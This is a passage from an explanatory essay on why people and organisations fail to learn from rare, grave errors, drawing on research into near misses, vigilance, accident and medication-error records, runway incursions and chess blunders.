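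An organisation may also learn a narrow lesson. *Driven to Distraction* mainly argues that failures people put down to human error absorb a great deal of an organisation's limited attention. If managers spend months on the person who pressed the wrong button, they have less time to deal with a corroded valve.

### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect and used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it stop choosing it and so never get the results that would correct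 them.

Suppose one option brings a gain of 1 60% of the time and a loss of 1 otherwise, while the alternative brings nothing. A learner keeps choosing the option until his losses exceed his gains, then gives it up for good. Four in ten learners stop after the first try. In the long run, two-thirds of all learners abandon the better option, believing it is worse than nothing. Denrell shows that a similar bias can arise even if learners only choose the option less often instead of giving it up.

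Doctors may behave like this after a patient comes to harm. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous bleeding. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reported in 2006 that after a patient bled badly on the drug, doctors in Ontario had about 21% lower odds of prescribing it to later patients, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. When a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, doctors did not prescribe it more often afterwards. A doctor can more easily see bleeding as the result of prescribing warfarin than a stroke as the result of not prescribing it, even though the stroke may be just as bad.

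It often makes sense to be overly cautious about a grave danger, just as it makes sense to put up with a smoke alarm that reacts to toast, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire. Decisions about warfarin are harder because both errors are grave. A doctor who withholds the drug to avoid causing a serious bleed can leave the patient at greater risk of a stroke.

### Dangers that most people never meet

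Suppose an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident each time. Someone who does it 500 times has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never having one. The table gives the same calculation for other dangers.

| Danger per act | No accident in 100 acts | In 500 acts | In 1,000 acts | In 5,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
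| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

If an act carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, nobody can work out that risk from their own record after doing it 500 times. The 61% who have had no accident would put the risk at zero, and the 30% who have had exactly one would put it at 1 in 500, twice the true figure. The estimates are right on average across everyone, but most people would underestimate the risk and the rest would overestimate it.

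Doctors see far more cases than their patients do, but even they may see too few to encounter a rare harm. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, consider seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which may affect as few as two children in 10,000. At that rate, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance.

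Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they have to discover the odds themselves. Half of their 100 students in Haifa read a description of each gamble. The others pressed two buttons to see sample outcomes, for as long as they liked, and then chose one button to play for money. In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

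The samplers typically looked at only 15 outcomes across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicted. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, while only six of the other 13 did. Recent outcomes also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of choices, and the first half only 59%. This would further reduce the influence of rare events, because they are seldom among the latest outcomes.

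Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute the result almost entirely to small samples. A student who has never seen the big loss doesn't know it exists, so he isn't giving it too little weight. According to prospect theory, the standard account of choices between described gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar applied the theory to the frequencies the students had actually seen, it predicted most of their choices. In Fox and Hadar's own experiment with 46 students, participants also accurately remembered the frequencies they had seen.

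Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people underweight rare events. A much larger analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, supports them. It combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The choices of people who read the odds and people who sampled outcomes differed by about 20 percentage points when one option was safe, and by much less when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of cases, people who could sample freely stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. But some difference remained even when the frequencies people saw were close to the true ones.

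The right remedy depends on why people ignore a danger. If the only reason is that they have never encountered it, telling them how common it is should be enough, but this will help less if they also give too little weight to what they have seen. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that people often give more weight to experience than to description, and that a warning has more influence before they start than after a run of safe results. A factory should therefore explain a machine's dangers before a new worker uses it, because the worker will be harder to convince after 500 safe shifts.

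Higher stakes make people look for more evidence, though not always much more. Wulff and colleagues found that people sampled only one or two more outcomes when they could lose points. In one set of experiments they describe, making rewards ten times as high raised the typical number of samples from 11 to 33, but a gap of 13 percentage points remained.

The money in these experiments was trivial. In Haifa, losing 32 points meant losing 64 cents. People presumably remember a death much better, but strong memories fade too. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe crash. The improvement lasted at least two months, but some of the risky driving returned in the third. Another study they cite, on the history of 1,300 settlements, found that people moved to safer ground after a great flood, but the second generation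 moved back towards the river.

### Near misses that look like successes

People could learn about a rare disaster from the many times it nearly happened. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. Atlantis completed its mission and NASA did little to investigate, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. This time the investigation led to 29 recommendations. Foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, according to Design World.

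Seven harmless foam strikes on the shuttle were very weak evidence that the eighth would be harmless. Even if each strike had a one in five chance of destroying the shuttle, it would have a 21% chance of surviving seven in a row. The strikes were much better evidence that foam came off often, which should have worried NASA.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, participants assessed the manager of a spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped disaster by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

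Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became complacent after a near miss when they noticed mainly that disaster had not happened, and cautious when they noticed how close it had come. A safety manager can influence which of these people notice by the way they describe an event, for example by reporting that "the foam missed the crew cabin by a metre" rather than that "the foam caused no damage to the crew cabin".

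### Learning from other people's disasters

Most people know that cliffs and high-voltage cables are dangerous without having been hurt by either. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed that monkeys can also learn a fear by watching. Laboratory-raised monkeys that had no fear of snakes became afraid of them after seeing another monkey react to a snake with terror. When Cook and Mineka edited videos so that the other monkey seemed terrified of flowers, the monkeys that watched did not learn to fear flowers. Learning by watching may therefore work best for dangers that monkeys' ancestors faced, and less well for modern hazards such as infusion pumps.

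People can also learn from words. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps reported in 2004 that people sweated at the sight of a particular face if they had received mild electric shocks while seeing it, watched somebody else receive the shocks, or merely been told to expect them. Their reactions were about equally strong in all three cases.

Hertwig and Wulff point out that stories preserve more of the original experience than statistics do, and a doctor will probably remember how one patient died better than a percentage. But the doctor can't learn from one story how often such deaths occur. People usually underestimate a rare harm when they learn about it from experience, but a vivid description can make them overestimate it. For example, parents who read detailed accounts of rare reactions to a vaccine may fear it too much and leave their child exposed to a disease that is more dangerous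 than the vaccine.

Laws can give people a common, mild consequence to learn from instead of a rare, terrible one. Someone who speeds past a school every day will probably never hit a child, but he may get a fine within a month. A law also protects people who never hear about the disaster behind it. The Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats for everyone on board, and two years later an international convention required ships to carry enough. A captain who follows this rule protects his passengers even if he has never lost a ship and doesn't understand the rule.

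Simulators let people make errors that would be fatal in real life, then try again. Airline pilots practise engine failures that many will never have in the air. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 experienced pilots in a simulator in 2013 and found that they handled emergencies well when these came as they did in training, but less reliably when similar ones came as a surprise. Pilots who always know when the engine will fail may mostly learn to pass the test, so instructors need to vary the timing and circumstances.

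### Watching for rare signals

People who know about a danger can still fail to notice it. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth tested volunteers with a clock that had a single pointer and no numbers. The pointer moved one step a second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. The volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

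Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also reported in 1948 that people did not get worse if he told them after each signal whether they had caught or missed it. In many similar tasks, people can still see the signal fairly well but need more evidence before they respond. In others, particularly when events come quickly and people have to compare them with something in memory, they also become worse at telling signals from everything else.

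Rare signals are easier to miss even at the start of a shift. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, much as an airport screener searches a bag. They varied the share of images that contained a tool but kept the images equally difficult.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed | Tools present per 1,000 images | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
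|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

Tools were fifty times rarer in the last case than in the first, but the number people missed fell only about twelvefold, so they missed a larger share of them. Because searches nearly always failed, people gave up sooner. Some of the misses may also have been hasty key presses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, though the study used simpler images. When Wolfe and colleagues allowed corrections with harder images, people still missed many rare targets.

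Radiologists show a similar effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of an American hospital, where fewer than 1% of the women had the disease. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same scans in a test where half the cases showed cancer. The stakes were far higher in the clinic, where any scan could belong to a patient. If attention to the consequences were enough to overcome rarity, the radiologists should have missed fewer cancers there.

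The decline over time is harder to find in real clinics. In 2024 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 specialists who had read mammograms from more than a million women in England. As the specialists worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, while the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. They could pause when they wanted to, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, and they were experts at the task. His result therefore shouldn't be applied to every job that involves looking for something rare.

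Several remedies help people find rare targets in the laboratory. Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona found in 2009 that large enough rewards for finding rare targets could restore people's detection rate. The rewards probably worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so people would also have raised more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more targets when they became rare again.

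Airports combine some of these remedies by inserting false weapons into X-ray images. The screener sees targets more often and learns at once if he has missed one. But if only one bag in a hundred contains a false weapon, the laboratory figures suggest that he will still miss about 30% of these weapons. Nobody knows how many real weapons get through, so it is also difficult to tell whether the inserted images help screeners find them.

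### Grave errors that people do not learn from

Delay, like rarity, can keep people from learning from a grave error. A rat can connect a flavour with an illness that begins hours later, but a smoker may have no symptoms for decades. Hertwig and Wulff show that smokers' risk of dying from lung cancer is low at first and climbs steeply with age. A 25-year-old who has smoked for years without falling ill has seen nothing to suggest that smoking is dangerous, even though the danger is neither small nor rare.

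When a mistake harms someone else, a person who gives that harm little weight will take too little care. Doctors generally care what happens to their patients, but they can't learn from an outcome they never hear about. An emergency doctor may send home a patient who dies the next day in a different hospital, and remember the case as a success.

Other errors go unnoticed even when the harm is obvious. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies in 2003. In the typical set, doctors had missed a major diagnosis involved in the death in about 24% of cases, and in 9% of cases the right diagnosis might have changed the outcome. Hospitals tend to choose puzzling deaths for autopsy, so the rate among all deaths is probably lower. Without an autopsy, most of these doctors would have had no reason to doubt their diagnosis.

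A missed breast tumour combines all of these difficulties. Fewer than one scan in a hundred shows cancer, a missed tumour may not be found for a year or more, and the woman suffers the harm. The radiologist never learns of the mistake unless somebody traces the old scan. Britain's breast screening programme therefore has its specialists review cancers that appear between screenings and take regular tests on difficult scans, with the answers given immediately.

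## What accident and medication records show

Few people see enough disasters to learn how often a small error leads to one, so insurers, hospitals and regulators pool cases from many workplaces. Most of these records contain far more mild events than serious ones, but the proportions depend partly on which events people report.

### The accident triangle

The best-known figures on accident severity come from Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company, who claimed in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1966 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, analysed 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that only damaged property and 600 near misses.

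Heinrich took his cases from insurance files and the records of industrial sites. Accounts of how many he used range from about 50,000 to more than 75,000. Nobody can check how he sorted them, because the files no longer exist. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele noticed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation. Manuele particularly doubted the number of no-injury accidents at the bottom of the triangle. These made up ten in eleven of Heinrich's accidents, and it is hard to believe that employers in the 1920s reported so many. Bird's 600 near misses came from interviews in which workers recalled them, not from accident reports.

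The proportions also vary between workplaces. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied accidents that American mines had to report between 2000 and 2012. The table compares their figures with Heinrich's, Bird's and two other sets.

| Records | Gravest level counted | Milder events for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 29 minor injuries, 300 accidents without injury |
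| Bird, 1966 | Serious injury | 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage, 600 near misses |
| British workplaces, mid-1990s | Death | 207 major injuries, 1,402 with three or more days off work, 2,754 minor injuries |
| Work in confined spaces, 1991 | Serious injury or death | 1.2 minor injuries |
| American mines, 2000–2012 | Permanently disabling injury | 62 injuries with lost or restricted days, 30 milder injuries, 14 events without injury |

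Below the top level, the mining figures form an upside-down triangle, with fewer events recorded at each lower level of severity. Mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, such as a roof fall or a fire that burns for more than half an hour. They don't have to report every dropped tool, so the figures leave out most of the minor events that would form the triangle's base.

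### Whether fewer minor accidents mean fewer deaths

People use the triangle to argue that mild events outnumber severe ones, which is usually true. They also use it to argue that reducing mild events will reduce severe ones in proportion.

The second claim would be true if chance alone determined how badly each accident ended. A worker who trips on a loose stair usually grabs the rail, sometimes bruises a knee and very occasionally breaks his neck, so fixing the stair prevents all three outcomes. Heinrich's ratio described 330 similar accidents happening to the same person, and the claim is plausible for those. But managers apply the ratio to whole companies, where the hazards that cause most injuries may not be the ones that cause deaths.

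Suppose a company has 1,000 injuries and 10 deaths over some years. Strains, cuts and trips cause 900 of the injuries and one of the deaths, and work at heights or near high voltage causes the rest. Halving the strains, cuts and trips would reduce injuries by 45% and deaths by 5%, while halving the accidents at heights and near high voltage would reduce injuries by 5% and deaths by 45%. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate will choose to reduce strains, cuts and trips.

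Michael Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the hazards killing the company's workers were unrelated to its sprains and strains. He had trouble persuading senior managers of this because they believed in the triangle. BP had a similar problem. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were running safely. Injury rates can fall because fewer people slip on wet floors, even when the pressure in a distillation tower is dangerous.

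Whole industries have also reduced minor injuries without reducing deaths. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl reported in 2010 that deaths in the oil and gas industry had stopped falling five to eight years earlier, although minor accidents had become much rarer. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.4 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, the rate of fatal injuries among all workers went from 3.4 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the fall in injuries may only be a fall in reporting, because employers can omit a sprain from their records more easily than a death, but even then the recorded injury rate was a poor guide to the death rate.

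Some evidence favours Heinrich. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared British railway incidents of different severity and found similar causes. In a much larger study, Yorio and Moore tested whether accidents at 27,446 mines in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Every kind of accident did when considered alone. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each injury with lost or restricted days multiplied them by 1.1.

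However, large mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of accident, neither injuries with lost days nor milder injuries significantly predicted a death. Permanently disabling injuries still did, with an odds ratio of 1.37. Reportable events that injured nobody also predicted a death, but only slightly, perhaps because the law requires mines to report events that could have killed someone.

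Yorio and Moore found something closer to a triangle when they measured severity by lost days. After allowing for hours worked, a mine that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with a mine that lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and no higher for mines that lost fewer. But they chose these cut-offs after trying several, and 100 lost days could mean one crushed leg or twenty sprained wrists. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't prove that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths. If bad management causes both sprains and deaths, handing out better gloves will prevent some sprains without reducing deaths.

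### Grading medication errors

Hospitals have a more detailed scale than Heinrich's. It comes from the American National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), and it sorts errors into nine categories by what happened to the patient. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* (Manias, Street and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 11,540 errors that staff reported at 16 Australian hospitals. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) applied it to 740 reports from Sweden.

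| NCC MERP category | Australia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| A: circumstances that could cause an error | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| B: error that did not reach the patient | 15.9% | 38.6% |
| C: reached the patient, no harm | 15.0% | 47.1% |
| D: reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm or treatment to prevent it | 61.5% | 11.2% |
| E: temporary harm that needed treatment | 5.8% | 2.7% |
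| F: temporary harm and a hospital stay, or a longer one | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| G: permanent harm | 0.07% | 0 |
| H: treatment needed to keep the patient alive | 0.01% | 0 |
| I: death | 0.04% | 0 |

(The Swedish categories add up to slightly more than 740 reports, so those percentages are approximate.)

Categories A to D mean no harm. They make up 93.4% of the Australian errors and, by Cottell and colleagues' count, 96.3% of the Swedish ones. Yet Manias and colleagues report "possible or probable harm" in 68.1% of the Australian cases, because they group category D with the harmful errors. Category D is the largest, so including it raises the share of errors counted as harmful about tenfold, from 6.6% to 68.1%.

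The scale records actual harm, which can be a poor guide to potential severity. One Swedish patient was prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate a day instead of 15 mg a week. Patients have died after continuing to take methotrexate daily, but this one noticed the error after swallowing the pills and came to no harm. The error therefore belongs in category C, the same category as a mix-up between two forms of the same painkiller.

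### How a case gets on file

Finland's health regulator, Valvira, investigates complaints from patients and relatives and gives opinions to the police. *What Severe Medication Errors Reported to Health Care Supervisory Authority Tell About* (Linden-Lahti, Takala and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 58 cases of any severity from 2013 to 2017 in which Valvira had found fault with the medication.

| Records | How cases arrived | Cases | No harm | Deaths |
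|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (Manias and colleagues) | Voluntary reports by staff | 11,540 | 93.4% | 0.04% |
| Sweden (Cottell and colleagues) | Reports by staff | 740 | 96.3% | 0 |
| Finland (Linden-Lahti and colleagues) | Complaints and police requests | 58 | 5% | 36% |

The share of deaths was over 800 times higher in the Finnish cases than in the Australian ones, probably in large part because of how the errors came to be reported. A nurse may report a late tablet because the hospital asks her to, but patients hardly ever complain to a national regulator about one. A family may well complain if a relative dies of an overdose.

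The effect of reporting follows from a simple equation:

**Odds that a case on file is fatal = odds that an error is fatal × (share of fatal errors reported ÷ share of other errors reported)**

Suppose one error in 1,000 is fatal. If staff report 5% of all errors regardless of outcome, one report in 1,000 will concern a death. If a regulator hears of half the fatal errors and one in 1,000 of the others, a third of its cases will be deaths. The same hospital could supply both sets of records in the same year.

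Staff reports have the opposite weakness. Linden-Lahti and colleagues note that reporting systems rarely capture fatal errors. The errors reported also depend on who files the reports. In the Australian hospitals, doctors were responsible for about 22% of the reported errors but filed under 2% of the reports, while nurses and midwives filed three-quarters. A nurse is more likely to notice a missed dose than a wrong drug that a doctor chose for a seemingly sound reason, so the reports probably overrepresent slips and lapses relative to mistakes.

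Staff can report only the errors they notice. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35,260 medication orders at an Australian children's hospital. It found evidence that staff had noticed only 9.3% of the prescribing errors made while the hospital used paper charts. Even if staff had reported every error they noticed, more than 90% would have been missing from the reports.

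### Fewer errors, a larger share of them harmful

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by checking prescriptions directly. In *Prescribing errors in children* (2023), Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues did this at Zurich's children's hospital before and after it introduced computerised ordering. A pharmacist reviewed the first day's prescriptions for 500 children from late 2018 and 500 from late 2019, and graded each error by the harm it could have done.

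The number of errors fell from 1,802 to 683, and the number that could have caused temporary harm fell from 422 to 284. The hospital also wrote more prescriptions in the second period, so the rates fell further than the counts. Errors that could have caused temporary harm fell by a smaller proportion than errors overall, so their share rose from 23.4% to 41.6%. Satir and colleagues report that the overall severity of harm "increased significantly", but this does not show that the computer had made prescribing more dangerous.

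| Zurich children's hospital | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions reviewed | 2,299 | 2,723 | +18% |
| All errors per 100 prescriptions | 78.4 | 25.1 | −68% |
| Errors unlikely to do harm (A–D), per 100 | 59.9 | 14.5 | −76% |
| Potentially harmful errors (E–I), per 100 | 18.4 | 10.5 | −43% |
| Share of errors that were potentially harmful | 23.5% | 42.0% | |

Both kinds of error became rarer, but the trivial ones fell faster. Before the change, about 80% of all errors were missing or incorrect details, such as the route for giving a drug. An on-screen form can require these details. The system did not check doses automatically, and the rate of potentially harmful dosing errors fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 per 100 prescriptions.

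The result here also depends on the denominator. Under the new system, changing a dose often created a new prescription, so the later prescription total partly reflects how the software counts. Measured per child, potentially harmful errors fell by 32% instead of 43%. A second pharmacist also graded a sample, and the two agreed on severity only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.158, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The fall in errors is large enough that some disagreement about severity wouldn't erase it, but the exact shares aren't reliable.

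In Westbrook and colleagues' study, a similar rise in the harmful share meant something different. On paper charts, 25.2% of errors were potentially harmful. In the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, while doctors were still learning to use the system, the share rose to 27.6%. The total error rate hardly changed, but potentially harmful errors became 62% more frequent after adjustment for differences between wards, patients and periods. A year later the harmful share was 28.7%, but the total error rate was 36% lower than on paper and potentially harmful errors were about as frequent as before.

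The harmful share of errors therefore rose when potentially harmful errors became rarer, became more common or stayed the same. Judging whether patients are safer requires the number of prescriptions as well as this share.

### Close calls on runways

Aviation regulators grade events by how close they came to a crash. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway (Flight Safety Foundation, 2018). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts an incursion in category A if the aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, B if there was a significant potential for one, C if there was ample time or distance to avoid one, and D if there was no immediate danger.

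The FAA recorded 1,758 runway incursions in the year to September 2024, nine of them in categories A or B. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the total fell by about 1% in 2025, but A and B incursions rose by 44%. Ryan infers that there were 13 A and B incursions that year. The FAA did not specify whether 2025 meant the fiscal or the calendar year.

An increase from nine to 13 is weak evidence that runways became more dangerous. If the risk stays the same and 22 serious incursions are spread randomly over two years, the split will be at least this uneven about half the time. Earlier counts also varied widely, falling from 19 in fiscal 2016 to eight in 2017. AVweb's *Study Finds Runway Incursion Hotspots at U.S. Airports* gives a peak of 21 in 2023 and seven the year after. Chance is less likely to explain a fall that large, though a comparison that starts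 from the worst year will usually show an improvement.

Over longer periods, total and serious incursions have often moved in opposite directions. Flying's *Serious U.S. Airport Runway Incursions are Declining, FAA Says* reports that serious ones declined over 20 years while the total rose. The total rose partly because the FAA broadened its definition in October 2007 to include events with no other aircraft nearby, and the yearly count jumped from 370 to about 1,000. Reynolds (2026), in *Runway safety incidents on the rise in Canada*, reports that Canada had a record 639 incursions in 2024, but high-risk ones have averaged about one a year since 2018, well below the previous decade.

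The causes also differ with severity. Ryan reports that pilot deviations accounted for nearly 62% of all incursions in fiscal 2024, while AVweb reports that controllers' errors contributed to most category A and B events. As at General Motors, a campaign aimed only at the most common error would miss much of what leads to the worst close calls.

Wilder (2026) reports that after the FAA dealt with confusing taxiway layouts at some airports, those airports had 77% fewer incursions per year. The FAA chose airports with unusually many incursions, and some would have improved anyway because their high counts were partly bad luck. But a change this large suggests that a good deal of what the FAA counts as pilot error depends on how taxiways are laid out and marked.

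### Which factors the records separate

A basic accident file gives only the number of harmful events, which is the result of the equation in the first section. Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries to each major one could mean that workers had fewer chances to suffer a major injury, that they took more care near dangerous machines, or that those machines had better guards.

The runway figures roughly account for the number of opportunities for error. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, gives 29.5 incursions per million take-offs and landings in 2024, of which 0.124 were serious. But the severity categories reflect both the error and what happened next. A pilot who crosses a runway without permission makes the same error whether the runway is empty or an airliner is about to land on it. The first case may be category D and the second category A, or category C if a controller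 notices in time. A low rate of serious incursions could therefore come from careful pilots, alert controllers or quiet runways.

Reviews of prescriptions separate more of the factors because they count the opportunities for error and give an error rate that doesn't depend on whether staff noticed the errors. In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, expert panels examined 368 potentially harmful errors from the period of paper prescribing and the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, and found evidence of harm from 40 of them. Staff had noticed fewer than one in six prescribing errors in either period, so their interventions probably explain only a minority of the errors with no evidence of harm. Many children evidently tolerated a wrong dose, though some harm may not have been recorded in their notes.

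Westbrook and colleagues also classed some medicines as high-risk. Comparing how often errors occurred in orders for these medicines and in the remaining orders gives a rough test of whether people err less often when an error could do more damage.

| Prescribing errors per 100 orders | High-risk medicines | Other medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Paper charts | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| First 70 days of electronic prescribing | 17.2 | 17.6 |
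| One year later | 13.2 | 11.5 |

Doctors made more errors per order with high-risk medicines than with others in two of the three periods, and about the same number in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing. They may still have taken more care with the high-risk medicines. These often need more complicated doses, and a doctor who concentrates on a hard calculation can easily do worse than one who barely thinks about an easy one. A researcher would have to compare equally difficult orders to find out whether the extra danger made doctors more careful, and hospital records don't include a measure of difficulty.

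## Chess, where the cost of every error is known

Chess records nearly provide a measure of how hard each decision was, which hospital records lack. Tournament players write down every move, and chess websites also store how long each one took, so a researcher can count every opportunity for error. Players can't get advice during a game or take a move back, so their moves show how often they err after correcting themselves in their heads, without anyone else catching their mistakes. An error does harm only if the opponent takes advantage of it.

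When few pieces remain, a tablebase shows how serious an error was without relying on anyone's judgment. It is a table of the result of perfect play from each position, which computers have built by working backwards from every possible final position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared players' moves with a tablebase for all positions of up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards.

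They took these positions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. After leaving out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse, they had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions. They focused on amateur games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves.

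### How much danger a position contains

Anderson and colleagues define a position's blunder potential, β, as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, β is 0.9, and someone who moved at random would blunder 90% of the time.

Real players do much better than that. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. His chance of blundering, which Anderson and colleagues call the γ-value, is then

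**γ = β ÷ [c − (c − 1)·β]**

His odds of blundering are 1/*c* those of a player who moves at random. The formula roughly fits the amateurs' blunder rates if *c* is about 15 and the tournament players' if *c* is about 100.

| Blunder potential | Random moves | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

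The tournament players usually had far more time and more to gain from winning, so the gap between 15 and 100 doesn't reflect skill alone.

Anderson and colleagues relate the γ-value to quantal response, in which people choose an action more often the higher its payoff. But their formula counts all blunders equally, whether the player gives up half a point by turning a win into a draw or a whole point by turning it into a loss. The γ-value therefore can't show whether players avoid the worse blunder more.

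A researcher could use the tablebase to find out, by taking winning positions that allow both kinds of blunder and estimating a separate *c* for each. A higher *c* for blunders that lose the game would mean that players avoid them more successfully, though perhaps only because they are easier to see. Leaving a queen where the opponent can take it, for example, is as conspicuous an error as a tenfold overdose.

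### Difficulty, skill and the clock

The positions players faced affected their blunder rate more than their skill did. A player's Elo rating measures skill based on past results. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the best players reach about 2800. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% against his opponent.

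Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Someone who compared only these error rates would rank the amateurs above some of the best players in the world. A hospital specialist who takes the hardest cases could be misjudged in the same way.

The time left on the clock also mattered less than the position. The amateurs' blunder rate rose sharply once they had less than about 10 seconds left, but hardly changed above that. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 blundered less often than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8.

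Anderson and colleagues also tested how well each factor predicts blunders, using 600,000 amateur decisions. Half of these were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from blunder potential alone were right in 73% of cases, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Predictions from a fuller description of the position were right in 75% of cases, and adding ratings and time did not improve them.

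This ranking partly reflects how much positions vary, from nearly harmless to nearly hopeless. Anderson and colleagues also compared different players facing the same decision, using 25 positions that came up very often. In these positions, a player's rating predicted blunders correctly 62% of the time. In a few positions, though, stronger players blundered more than weaker ones. The players in the examples given already had a forced win, so they weren't gambling for a better result. Anderson and colleagues do not explain why stronger players did worse.

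### Larger errors when one side is ahead

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. Researchers evaluate these with chess engines, programs that play better than any human. An engine scores a position in pawns, so +1 means the player to move has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. The size of an error is the value of the engine's best move minus the value of the move the player made.

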